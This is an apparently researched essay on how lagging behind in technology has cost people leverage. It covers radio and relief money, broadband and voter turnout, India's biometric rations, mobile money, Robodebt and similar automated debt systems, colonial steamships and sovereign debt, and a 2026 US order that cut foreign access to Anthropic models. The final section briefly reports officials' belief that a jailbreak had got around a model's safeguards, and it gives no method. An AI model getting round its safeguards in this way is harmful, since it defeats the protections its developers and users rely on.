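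There is also a good case that the first workers harmed by AI will be harder to ignore than factory workers were. The jobs most exposed so far are in coding and other office work, which graduates often do. Graduates vote and donate to campaigns more than other people do, and many who are lawyers, journalists or officials know how to get a law changed. Graduates might therefore win stronger protection before most other workers need it. They also tend to live in large cities with many kinds of employer. Import competition did the most damage where graduates were scarce, so these cities may adapt better.

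Professionals might win protection only for themselves. A rule that a lawyer must sign every contract would protect lawyers but not call-centre workers. The first people affected may be young graduates looking for their first job, who vote less than their older colleagues. Professionals also get some of their influence from having expertise that others need, and AI could make that expertise less scarce.

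Many workers are exposed to AI but have not lost much so far. Software developers, for example, have had little reason to organise while employers were still hiring more of them. The miners lost even though they already had a union. Few developers belong to one, so if employers started to need them less, developers would have to build a union while their leverage was already falling.

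## What happened to people slow to adopt earlier media and digital services?

During the Great Depression, American counties where few households owned a radio got less relief money than similar counties where many did. This is the most direct evidence that adopting a technology late can cost people political influence. Later technologies had more mixed effects, partly because people can fall behind in different ways. Politicians may not hear them, or they may be unable to use a service that has gone digital. An automated system may also judge them wrongly and leave them no practical way to contest the result, which can happen even to people who are online all day.

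### Radio and relief money

The US government's emergency relief programme paid out $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935, and at its peak supported more than 20 million people. Washington gave money to the states, and each governor passed it on to the counties. Radio was still spreading at the time, and about 63% of households in New Jersey had a radio, compared with 5% in Mississippi.

Strömberg (1999), in *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, used data on about 3,000 counties to test whether governors gave more relief money to places where more people listened to the radio. Suppose two counties each have 10,000 adults, half of whom vote, and one voter in ten would switch to a governor who promised more relief. If 60% of people in the first county hear his promise on the radio, he gains 300 votes there. If only 20% hear it in the second, he gains 100. He therefore has a reason to offer the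 first county more, even if both are equally poor.

For each extra percentage point of households with a radio, a county got about 0.6% more relief per person. Strömberg estimated that one in ten people who got a radio started voting because of it, but only about a tenth of the extra relief came from higher turnout.

Counties with more radios were also richer, but this should have hidden radio's effect on relief, because governors gave richer counties less. Strömberg allowed for unemployment, wages, property values, education, race and much else. The published version, *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004), also used differences in woodland and in how well the ground conducts radio signals. People buy fewer radios where reception is bad, and governors had no reason to consider soil conductivity when distributing relief. Woodland is a weaker test, since people in forested counties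 may do different work and need different amounts of help. With this method, raising radio ownership by one standard deviation increased relief by 9%, compared with 11% in the earlier version.

Radio helped rural counties most, probably because newspapers were expensive to deliver there. It raised a rural county's relief by about 20% compared with an otherwise identical urban one.

In Strömberg's model, each governor has a fixed budget, so any money that radio brings to one county comes from another. If that is roughly right, a county could lose relief because people in neighbouring counties bought radios. The data can't confirm this, because they compare counties with one another and don't follow each county's relief as radio spread. More people may also have applied for relief because they learned from radio that they were entitled to it. People without radios would have missed out for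 that reason too.

People who couldn't read were even worse off than those without radios. Each extra percentage point of illiteracy was associated with about 2% less relief. Counties with many Black residents got less relief despite being poorer, but this gap disappeared once Strömberg accounted for literacy, turnout and radio ownership. This doesn't rule out discrimination by the governors, since southern states had kept Black citizens from voting and given them worse schools.

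More recent American data show a similar pattern. According to *Media activity and public spending*, a county twice as far as average from the centre of its media market gets 3.4% less in government grants per person.

### Broadband kept some people away from the polls

Broadband had a different effect on voting. In Germany it originally ran over copper telephone wires, which could carry it only about 4.2 kilometres from the local exchange. Engineers had chosen the sites of West Germany's exchanges in the 1960s, when distance made no difference to a phone call, so whether a small town was within range of broadband was a matter of luck. Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014), in *E-lections*, compared towns that shared an exchange but were on opposite sides of the limit.

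Going from no broadband to full coverage cut turnout by about 3.5 percentage points. The spread of broadband could explain more than a third of the fall in turnout in these towns between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. Before broadband existed, turnout had changed similarly in the lucky and unlucky towns, which makes the result more convincing. Falck and colleagues think turnout fell because people watched less television, which had given them some political news, and spent more time on online entertainment. In East Germany, they found no clear effect, but their estimates there were very imprecise.

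Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019), in *Internet and Politics*, found a similar effect in English local elections. They isolated the effect of broadband by using rainfall, which makes networks more expensive to maintain. Each extra percentage point of households with broadband lowered turnout by about 0.2 points, and the drop was concentrated in areas with more young and less-educated people. Councils with more broadband in their areas also seemed to spend less, especially on social housing and social services. Gavazza and colleagues call the spending evidence tentative, but if it holds up, poorer residents lost public money after getting broadband, the reverse of what happened with radio.

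These results come mostly from the years before social media became important in politics. *Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era* (Poy and Schueller, 2016) found that a later broadband programme in the Italian province of Trento raised turnout in national elections.

Mobile internet also changed what people thought of their governments. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web browsing. In the average region, 39% of people gained coverage between 2008 and 2017. This expansion lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. The effect was larger among rural and poorer people and appeared only where governments didn't censor the internet.

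Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean less influence. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G made people more aware of real corruption scandals, and that approval of the cleanest governments rose. In Europe, governing parties lost 4.7 percentage points of the vote, which gave politicians a good reason to worry about what voters were reading. But turnout also fell by 2 points, and populist parties were the only opposition parties to gain votes. The study couldn't determine how much of the distrust came from false stories.

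Better access can help people be heard, but only if they use it to follow or take part in politics. The share of people who use AI is therefore weak evidence of who has influence. A farmer who uses a chatbot may earn more without getting any more attention from his member of parliament.

### Fingerprints for food rations

People lose money slowly when they go unheard, but they can lose a service the same day they can't reach it, as some poor families in the Indian state of Jharkhand did.

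India's largest welfare programme sells heavily subsidised grain through local shops. Dealers were stealing some of it, so in 2016 Jharkhand began installing machines that checked each customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. In ten districts, where the programme covered about 15 million people, researchers randomly chose which areas would get the machines first and compared them with areas still waiting.

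*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that fingerprint machines alone did not reduce theft. A fingerprint proves who came to the shop but not how much grain they took home, so a dealer could still hand over 30 kilos and record 35.

Most families received about as much as before. But 23% of households had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card when the trial began, and the value of the food they received fell by about 10%. That is a loss of about 2% across all households, which an official looking at the average could easily have missed.

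In July 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. If a dealer's records implied that he should have 500 kilos left over, the state sent him 500 kilos less. Theft fell sharply, but many dealers had already sold the missing grain, so they passed some of the shortage on to their customers. The state dropped the policy after a few months.

Jharkhand was also cancelling ration cards it believed to be fake. The Wire reported that close to 88% of the cancelled cards in the researchers' sample belonged to genuine households. Altogether, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point during the reforms.

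The researchers concluded that the reforms reduced corruption but substantially harmed genuine recipients. Drèze and several co-authors called this summary misleading in their reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. Theft fell only during the short period when the state cut shipments, so they described the result as "pain without gain". That seems a fair description of the fingerprint checks themselves. The later fall in theft was real, but the state achieved it by using the records to control dealers, which it could have done while still serving people whose cards weren't linked.

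The same economists had earlier studied biometric payment cards for workers and pensioners in another Indian state, Andhra Pradesh. Payments became faster and less money disappeared, without people losing access. Officials had kept paying people who didn't yet have a card. Similar technology caused much less harm where people could still be paid the old way.

### Mobile money reached poor people quickly

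In Kenya, the mobile money service M-Pesa reached most poor people within a few years. M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007, lets people send money by text message and exchange it for cash at a local shop. Among Kenyans living on less than $1.25 a day, the share using it rose from under 20% in 2008 to 72% in 2011.

William Jack and Tavneet Suri (2014) found that when Kenyan households suffered a setback such as an illness or a lost job, those without the mobile money service M-Pesa cut their spending by about 7%. Households that used M-Pesa hardly cut theirs, because friends and relatives could send them money through it. Suri and Jack (2016) later compared areas where many M-Pesa shops had opened with areas where few had, and estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty.

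Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere (2019) dispute the poverty estimate, partly because they think it leaves out failed businesses and growing debt. The finding about setbacks is easier to believe, because it comes from tracking the same households over time and has a simple explanation.

Ordinary phone calls had already helped some poor traders. In the Indian state of Kerala, Robert Jensen (2007) found that fishermen who could phone ahead to several markets stopped landing fish where nobody wanted to buy them. Their profits rose by about 8%, and the price of fish fell by about 4%, so customers without phones gained too.

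Mobile phones suited people with very little money. They could share a handset, buy a few minutes of calls at a time and charge the phone at a shop if they had no electricity at home. People who were slow to join M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, could still use cash. Cheap AI tools that work on an ordinary phone could spread in the same way.

M-Shwari, a loan service launched in Kenya in 2012, uses customers' phone and M-Pesa histories to decide who can borrow. Tavneet Suri, Prashant Bharadwaj and William Jack (2021) compared people just above and just below the credit score needed for a loan. Those who qualified were about 6 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed after a setback. So an automated judgement can help people even if they can't see how it works. Being refused a loan also does less damage than being charged a false debt, because the applicant keeps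 what she already had.

### How automated systems produced false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme created false debts by dividing a year's income into equal parts. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010–11. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had figures for the whole year. Software compared the two sets of records and produced debts as follows:

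1. A student claims benefits for the first half of the year and correctly reports that she has no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$26,000 in the second half.
2. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits.
3. A notice asks her to explain the difference. She may need payslips from years ago, perhaps from an employer that has closed.
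4. If she can't provide them, or never sees the notice, the agency uses the average and tells her to repay her benefits.

By the end of 2016, the Australian government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week under its Robodebt scheme, about as many as officials had previously handled in a year, LSJ reports. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging income would not comply with the law. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

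In Michigan, a system called MiDAS went further and accused people of fraud. It compared unemployment claims with employers' records and could spread a worker's earnings over weeks when she hadn't worked. It then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that she had stopped checking once she found a job. If she didn't reply within ten days, the system could automatically find that she had committed fraud. She then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

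The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Among other findings, in which officials had played some part, 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly how much the officials helped, but the officials didn't prevent most of the damage.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal depended more on people and on a harsh law. From 2013 the tax office used a model to score benefit applications for risk, and according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), not being Dutch raised an applicant's score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications but weren't told why the scores were high. The tax office often stopped payments during an investigation and demanded documents without explaining what was missing. Parents who had made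 even a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros.

The model selected only some of these families. The tax office also investigated entire childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects, so removing the software would not have prevented the scandal.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
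|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | More than 400,000 | More than 40,000 parents | About 40,000 |
| Automated stage began | July 2015 | 2013 | October 2013 |
| Government changed course | November 2019 | Late 2019 | August 2015 |
| Main source of pressure | Lawsuit backed by legal aid | Journalists, members of parliament and parents' lawyers | Lawsuits |
| Repayment or compensation | From 2020 | From 2020 | Refunds from 2017, $20 million settlement in 2022 |

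### What better access could have changed

Better access would have protected some of these people. The Royal Commission criticised the Australian government for overlooking how many welfare recipients could not manage an online system. In Michigan, a letter or a phone call would have reached many people who never saw the questionnaire. A chatbot could also help someone find the relevant rule and write an appeal. Chatbots seem to help people who complain about their banks in this way.

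But internet access didn't fix errors in how the government calculated debts. Deanna Amato, an Australian with a job and an internet connection, learned of a supposed A$2,754 debt only after the government had taken her tax refund. Victoria Legal Aid took her case to court. When the government checked her actual fortnightly pay, it found that she owed A$1.48.

Individual appeals could also succeed without changing the system. From 2017, members of an Australian appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge these rulings in a higher court, where the issue would have become public, and it kept sending notices to everyone else. It also cancelled an earlier legal aid client's debt before a judge could rule on the scheme. It did not concede in court that such a debt was unlawful until Amato's case in November 2019.

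That concession led to much wider repayment. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's banking regulator, records that the government settled a class action, reduced all debts based on averaging to zero and apologised in June 2020. Services Australia, the agency that runs welfare payments, says the government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

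In the Netherlands, a human already reviewed the applications that the model flagged, so a right to human review alone would not have protected parents. They needed a reviewer who knew why the model had flagged them and could excuse a small mistake. Until October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the tax office's view that the law required full repayment, so even parents with good lawyers usually lost.

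People in all three places had very little leverage over the agencies that accused them. They couldn't withhold their work, and many depended on the same agency for their next payment. They relied on lawyers, reporters and politicians who could force the release of documents. Voters helped less than one might expect. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but two months later Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats, and he stayed in office.

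## How did technology gaps cost societies their independence in the colonial era?

By one count, Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4% in 1914. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to his 2010 history of Western conquest, Daniel Headrick examines how they were able to gain their empires. He concludes that new technology was necessary but not sufficient in nineteenth-century Africa and Asia.

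A technology gap could cause a society to lose control of its own affairs through trade and debt as well as conquest. British factories took markets from Indian textile workers, and European lenders gained control of much of the public finances of Egypt and the Ottoman Empire. Trade and debt are closer than conquest to what people behind in AI might face, because they can shift control without an army.

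### Steamships, quinine and machine guns

In the early nineteenth century, European expansion was getting difficult. Britain lost a war in Afghanistan, France conquered Algeria only with heavy losses, and disease kept nearly all Europeans out of inland Africa.

Steam gunboats could travel up rivers against the current and threaten places that sailing warships couldn't reach. In 1842, during the First Opium War, a British fleet with steamers went up the Yangtze to the Grand Canal, where it could block grain shipments to Beijing. China's government soon signed a treaty on British terms.

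Malaria had protected inland Africa from European conquest better than any army. Saylor Academy's *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies* argues that ships and guns were enough for Europeans to dominate Asia, but that they could not conquer Africa until they had quinine, a malaria drug made from tree bark. In 1854 the crew of a British steamer took quinine regularly while exploring the Niger, and none of them died of malaria.

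Then guns improved. A soldier with a musket could fire two or three shots a minute, while the Maxim machine gun, invented in 1884, could fire up to ten a second. Headrick says the new firearms made conquest possible, and also cheap, easy and rapid. The low cost mattered because European voters and parliaments were often unwilling to pay much for colonies.

The battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, shows the gap at its widest. On 2 September 1898, a British-led army under Herbert Kitchener fought the Mahdist state, whose founders had driven Egypt out of Sudan in the 1880s. Churchill, who fought in the battle as a cavalry officer, put the Mahdist losses in *The River War* at 9,700 killed, 10,000 to 16,000 wounded and 5,000 captured. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* puts the losses of Kitchener's army at 48 killed and 434 wounded, which means about 200 Mahdists died for each soldier they killed.

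Even within Kitchener's army, rifle quality seems to have mattered. The Mahdists' first attack stopped about 800 yards from the British division. The attackers got within 300 yards of the army's Sudanese battalions, which had an older rifle. Training could explain some of that difference.

The battle was also closer at one point than the totals suggest. The Mahdist leader planned for two forces to attack together, but they arrived one after the other, so a single brigade had time to turn and face each. By the end it had barely three rounds of ammunition per man. Churchill thought a simultaneous attack would have made the brigade's position almost hopeless, though he didn't think it would have changed the result of the battle.

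Fifteen years earlier, the Mahdists had destroyed an Egyptian army led by a British officer, William Hicks, even though it also had modern rifles, artillery and machine guns. Hicks's men were poorly trained, far from the river and short of water. Kitchener conquered Sudan for Britain with gunboats, a new railway across the desert and disciplined troops, about two-thirds of whom were Egyptian or Sudanese.

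### How Indian cotton workers lost their markets

India was the world's main producer of cotton textiles until the late eighteenth century, and Lancashire was the latecomer. *The Indian challenge and the rise of Manchester* (Parthasarathi, 2023) describes customers for Indian cloth from ancient Rome to Japan and argues that Manchester's industry grew in response to Indian competition. British wool and linen producers wanted protection from Indian cloth, and Parliament banned imports of printed Indian cottons in 1701 and white ones in 1721, except for re-export.

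British workers were too expensive to copy Indian methods, which used a great deal of labour. Broadberry and Gupta, in *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence*, argue that this pushed British manufacturers to look for machines that saved labour. Whether the machines made British cloth competitive depended on two ratios:

Relative labour cost = (British wage ÷ Indian wage) ÷ (British output per worker ÷ Indian output per worker)

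| Britain compared with India | 1770 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 6 times | 5.2 times |
| Output per worker | about 2.5 times | about 16 times |
| Labour cost of the same amount of cloth | about 2.4 times | about 0.3 times |

In 1820, Indian workers could have matched Lancashire's labour costs only by accepting about a third of their existing pay, which was already less than a fifth of the British level. These estimates are rough because Broadberry and Gupta assume that Indian productivity did not change and infer most of the improvement in British productivity from falling prices.

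Spinners, who were mostly women, probably lost the most. Around 1780, turning 100 pounds of cotton into very fine yarn took about 2,000 hours of work in Britain and, by one rough estimate, 50,000 in India. Over the next 40 years the real price of the finest British yarn fell by a factor of 15, while the price of plain cotton cloth fell by a factor of less than four. Indian weavers who bought the cheap yarn could stay in business longer.

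The cost of shipping also protected Indian producers at home for a while. British cloth had only about 10% of the Indian market in 1850, but its share reached 60% in the early 1880s. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson's *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (2008) reports that India's share of world industrial output fell from about 25% in 1750 to 2% in 1900. Much of that drop reflects rapid growth elsewhere, so it doesn't mean Indian output fell by the same proportion.

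### Was it the machines, the Mughals or the British Empire?

Clingingsmith and Williamson think India's industrial decline began before British machines could have caused it. As the Mughal Empire broke up in the eighteenth century, wars and heavier rents hurt farming, and grain became more expensive. Weavers spent much of their income on grain, so employers had to pay them more, which made Indian cloth less competitive. They attribute the decline mainly to conditions inside India from about 1760 to 1810, and mainly to British productivity and cheaper transport from 1810 to 1860.

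The later part of this account is consistent with Broadberry and Gupta's findings, but the earlier part fits their figures less well. In their data, wages rose faster in Lancashire than in India between 1770 and 1790, which should have helped Indian producers. India's exports to Britain also held up until the 1790s. The Mughal collapse may have weakened the industry, but British machines seem to have caused most of the decline in its exports.

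Economic historians disagree about the effects of British trade policy. O'Brien and others argue that Britain's bans on Indian cloth gave British cotton manufacturers an important start. Broadberry and Gupta think the bans had little effect either way, because merchants got around them and because protection reduces the pressure to innovate. But their conclusion concerns Britain's home market, and by the nineteenth century Britain also controlled India's tariffs. Around 1840, Indian cotton goods paid a 10% duty in Britain, while British ones paid 3.5% in India.

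India's colonial government raised import duties around 1860 because it needed money. Manchester's manufacturers complained that this gave Indian mills an unfair advantage, and *Trade Policy, 1800–1947* describes Lord Salisbury, the minister responsible for India, as sympathetic to them. By 1882 the government had abolished all the cotton duties. When it brought them back in the 1890s, Henry James, a Lancashire member of parliament, called them "a dead weight" on the county's trade, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The government then taxed cloth from Indian mills at the same 3.5% rate as imports, so the duty no longer protected the mills.

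A tariff probably couldn't have saved hand spinning when the cost difference was so large, but it could have given Indian factories more time to adopt the same machines. Modern mills opened in Bombay in the 1850s, and even without much protection, they helped push the British share of the market back to about 50% by 1914. When India gained more control over its tariffs after the First World War, it used them against British cloth. Unlike Indian textile workers, Lancashire's voters could put pressure on the government that set India's duties.

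Some Indians welcomed closer economic ties with Britain. The India Forum (2025) describes how the Bengali industrialist Dwarkanath Tagore supported European settlement because he thought it would bring in capital and industry. The *Bengal Herald*, a newspaper with Indian owners, wanted free trade in both directions and called Britain's duties on Indian goods "disgraceful to a free country."

India lost much of its independence before British cotton machinery arrived, so the machinery did not cause that loss. The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 with the help of his own commander and local bankers. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The company could also use its power as a buyer, and after 1760 it sometimes offered Bengal's weavers less than their costs. Political defeat left Indian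 producers with fewer ways to respond when the machines arrived.

### How lenders gained control of Egyptian and Ottoman finances

The Ottoman and Egyptian governments borrowed partly to catch up with Europe. The Ottoman Empire took its first foreign loan in 1854 to help pay for the Crimean War, and by the early 1870s it was borrowing every year. Egypt's ruler, Ismail, spent heavily on railways, canals and telegraphs, as well as on palaces. Both governments sold many of their bonds well below face value, which made the loans more expensive than they looked. A government that sells a £100 bond paying 5% interest for £60 pays 8.3% a year on the money it receives.

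In October 1875, the Ottoman government announced that it could not pay full interest on its debt. At a meeting in London that month, a lawyer for its creditors put its foreign debt at £214.5 million and its yearly revenue at £21.7 million. *'Impossible to provide an accurate estimate'* (Stolz, 2021) shows that even the creditors' own experts didn't think anyone could calculate the debt exactly. But the lawyer used the size of the debt figure to argue that the British government had a duty to step in.

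The British foreign secretary at first refused, because private investors had always taken such risks themselves. The creditors already had a well-funded organisation, the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, which collected information, lobbied politicians and negotiated for them. Within three years, the European powers agreed to negotiate with the Ottoman government on the creditors' behalf.

The result was the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, created in 1881. It collected about a quarter of the state's revenue, including taxes on salt and alcohol, and sent the money directly to the creditors' banks. Most of its staff were Ottoman subjects, but a council of mainly European creditors ran it. At its peak it had about 9,000 employees, more than the Ottoman finance ministry.

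Egypt lost control in stages:

1. In 1875, Ismail sold Egypt's shares in the Suez Canal to Britain for about £4 million.
2. In 1876 he stopped paying his creditors and then accepted a debt commission, the Caisse de la Dette, that received certain taxes directly. A British and a French official supervised the rest of the country's finances.
3. In 1878 a Briton became finance minister and a Frenchman became minister of public works. Ismail dismissed them the next year, and Britain and France got the Ottoman sultan, his formal superior, to depose him.
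4. Early in 1882, Egypt's assembly demanded the right to vote on the part of the budget not reserved for the debt. Britain and France objected.
5. Nationalists led by an army officer, Ahmed Urabi, gained control of the government. Britain bombarded Alexandria in July, defeated Urabi in September and occupied the country.

Egypt still had its own ruler and cabinet, and it formally remained part of the Ottoman Empire until 1914. Evelyn Baring, the most powerful man in the country, was officially only Britain's consul-general. From 1884, the British government expected Egyptian ministers to follow its advice on important questions or resign, so Egyptians could petition the same ministries as before, but the ministers could no longer decide these questions themselves.

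Britain occupied Egypt partly because of its debt and partly to protect the Suez Canal, Britain's shortest route to India. *Sovereign Debt and International Financial Control*, a chapter by Ali Coşkun Tunçer, points out that the Ottoman Empire had a larger debt than Egypt but kept its political sovereignty. The Globalist presents the 1881 agreement as partly the sultan's own choice, because it preserved his access to loans and avoided direct control by European governments.

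Tunçer argues that the Debt Administration, which historians used to describe as plain economic imperialism, also helped the Ottoman state borrow more cheaply, because lenders came to trust it to pay. The historian Murat Birdal found that the bondholders sometimes supported the Ottoman government against European merchants' treaty privileges, because a richer treasury was more likely to repay them. This suggests that Europeans did not all share the same interests. Even so, the creditors wanted a government that could pay them, whether or not it answered to its people. Turkey made its last payment on the old debt in 1954, a century after the first loan.

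### How Ethiopia, Siam and Japan stayed independent

Ethiopia stayed independent by winning a war. In 1889 its emperor, Menelik II, signed a treaty with Italy in two languages. The Amharic version allowed him to conduct foreign relations through Italy, while the Italian version required him to, which would have made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate. Menelik rejected the treaty, repaid an Italian loan and kept buying weapons. According to Churchill, most of the weapons came through French channels. Italy itself had supplied some while it still hoped to control him.

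At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, an Ethiopian army of roughly 100,000 defeated about 17,000 Italian and Eritrean soldiers and killed around 6,000 of them. Most of the Ethiopians had rifles, and the army also had artillery. Emperor Menelik had persuaded regional rulers who had often fought one another to join him, and had found ways to feed a huge army in the mountains. The Italians advanced in separate columns with poor maps and lost contact with one another. Later that year, Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

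But Ethiopia had bought its weapons without building much industry to produce new ones. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941. Menelik had also used his rifles to conquer peoples to the south, including many Oromo, who lost land and self-government to another African power.

Siam, now Thailand, avoided conquest mainly through diplomacy and reform. An 1855 treaty with Britain limited Siam's import duties to 3% and let British subjects answer to their own consul instead of Siamese courts. In 1893, French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims to most of what is now Laos. Three years later, Britain and France agreed to leave the centre of the country independent, which kept a buffer between British Burma and French Indochina.

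King Chulalongkorn also replaced semi-independent local rulers with salaried officials so he could tax and govern the land he claimed. He hired a Belgian as his general adviser, Britons for finance, Germans for railways and Danes for the navy and police. A single foreign government would have found it hard to control them all. Siam took no foreign loan until 1905, long after Egypt's bankruptcy had shown the danger of borrowing abroad.

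Japan went furthest in learning to do the work itself. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and it signed treaties much like Siam's. After a change of government in 1868, it introduced a national land tax, conscription and compulsory schooling. In the mid-1870s the government employed about 500 foreign engineers, teachers and other experts, usually on contracts of a few years. It opened an engineering college whose Japanese graduates replaced many of the foreigners. These experts worked for the Japanese government and had to leave when their contracts ended, whereas Egypt's foreign controllers answered to its creditors.

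| | Egypt | Siam | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign borrowing | First loan in 1862, default in 1876 | First loan in 1905 | Small loans in 1870 and 1873, then almost none until the late 1890s |
| Foreign experts | Creditors and occupying power chose the most powerful ones | King hired them from several countries | Government hired them for fixed terms and trained replacements |
| Regained full control of tariffs | 1930 | 1920s | 1911 |

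Japan spent decades trying to change its treaties. Foreign governments wanted Western-style laws and courts before they would give up their citizens' privileges, so Japan rewrote its legal codes. In 1894, Britain agreed to give up its separate courts in Japan from 1899, and Japan regained control of its tariffs in 1911. By then it had taken Taiwan and annexed Korea, on which it had imposed an unequal treaty of its own in 1876.

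### Did technology decide who won?

Technology explains the timing of the conquest of Africa well. Europeans had traded on the coast for four centuries but controlled little of the interior. They took most of it within a few decades of getting steamships, quinine and better guns. Technology explains the conquest of India much less. Headrick credits Britain's early victories there to tactics and organisation more than weapons, and Indian rulers could buy good muskets and cannon too. The East India Company could pay its mostly Indian soldiers reliably, and it benefited from rivalries among Indian states.

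Disease sometimes mattered more than either. It devastated the peoples of the Americas and helped the Spanish conquer them, while in Africa it killed the invaders. Yet a state with enough money and determination could accept heavy losses. When France took Madagascar in 1895, it lost nearly 6,000 men to disease and only about 25 in battle.

The societies that kept their independence offer limited lessons, because they are few and some that lost it did similar things. Burma hired foreign experts and sent students to Europe, but Britain finished conquering it in 1885. Madagascar also lost its independence, despite having schools, a written legal code and foreign military instructors. Rivalry among the colonial powers probably saved Siam partly because of its location. In much of Africa, the same rivalry sped up conquest because each power wanted to claim land before the others did.

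State capacity seems to be the most useful common factor, since it let governments put foreign technology to use. Menelik needed an army that could stay together to use his rifles, and Japan needed a government that could collect taxes to pay its engineers. Both needed some luck as well. State capacity also helps explain why a technology's arrival and its intensity of use, which Comin and Mestieri measure separately, can affect power so differently.

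### How closely does AI resemble colonial technology?

The debt cases are the most useful comparison for AI. The Ottoman sultan chose to take his first foreign loan, and many of Ismail's railways and canals were useful. Some local people also gained from the arrangements that limited their governments. Large Egyptian landowners sold cotton to Europe, and bankers in Istanbul had their own representative on the Ottoman debt council. A government could similarly come to depend on a foreign AI supplier through a series of sensible contracts, with support from local firms that profit from the arrangement.

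Its ministries would keep their names and staff, as Egypt's did. To check whether they still made the decisions, we could ask who can change the system's instructions, refuse its advice or replace the supplier. Japan's approach to foreign experts suggests training replacements before the contract ends as a precaution.

The colonial comparison is weakest on conquest. Colonial governments killed people who resisted, took land and gave Europeans legal privileges because of their race. Buying AI from a foreign company involves none of this, although the company's home government may be able to pressure the buyer. Most colonised people also had no vote for the government that ruled them, with exceptions such as Māori, who had seats in New Zealand's parliament from 1867. By contrast, most people outside the AI frontier today are citizens of independent states.

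AI is also much easier to copy than an industrial economy was. Lancashire's lead over Indian spinners lasted for generations, while open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A country can keep a model it has downloaded, but the model would protect it only until rivals had something much better. Ethiopia kept its rifles, but by 1935 they were no match for Italian aircraft. To stay protected, a country would have to keep getting newer models and the chips to run them.

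People today could have less bargaining power than those under colonial rule. Colonial governments needed local soldiers, clerks, farmers and taxpayers, and they wanted local customers. When Indians boycotted British cloth in the early 1930s, Lancashire's mills lost sales they could not easily replace. Railway workers, miners and dockers across the British and French empires also won concessions by striking. A foreign power or company that could run its operations with AI would have less to fear from a boycott in a poor country, and almost nothing to fear from a strike.

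## What leverage do countries have when others control the AI they use?

A country that relies on foreign AI can lose it within hours if the company that runs it, or that company's government, decides to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government did this to its allies without warning and reversed the decision 18 days later.

### The access order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and kept a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5, for selected organisations. On 12 June, it received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of everyone on a shared cloud service, so that night it switched both models off for all its customers. *US order to block foreign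 access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models. Earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware.

Lutnick didn't explain the security concern in his letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed to believe they had found a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It doubted that any company can yet make a model nobody can jailbreak, and argued that the same standard would therefore stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical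 facts.

The government may have had other motives. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted the company in response. Fortune (2026) suggests the order might have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic itself. But officials also got OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners, so their concern probably went beyond one company.

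Allied governments had very little say. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). EU officials opened talks with the White House because Anthropic couldn't lift the order itself. According to The Decoder, a European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) notes that Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without the models because of the cybersecurity risks.

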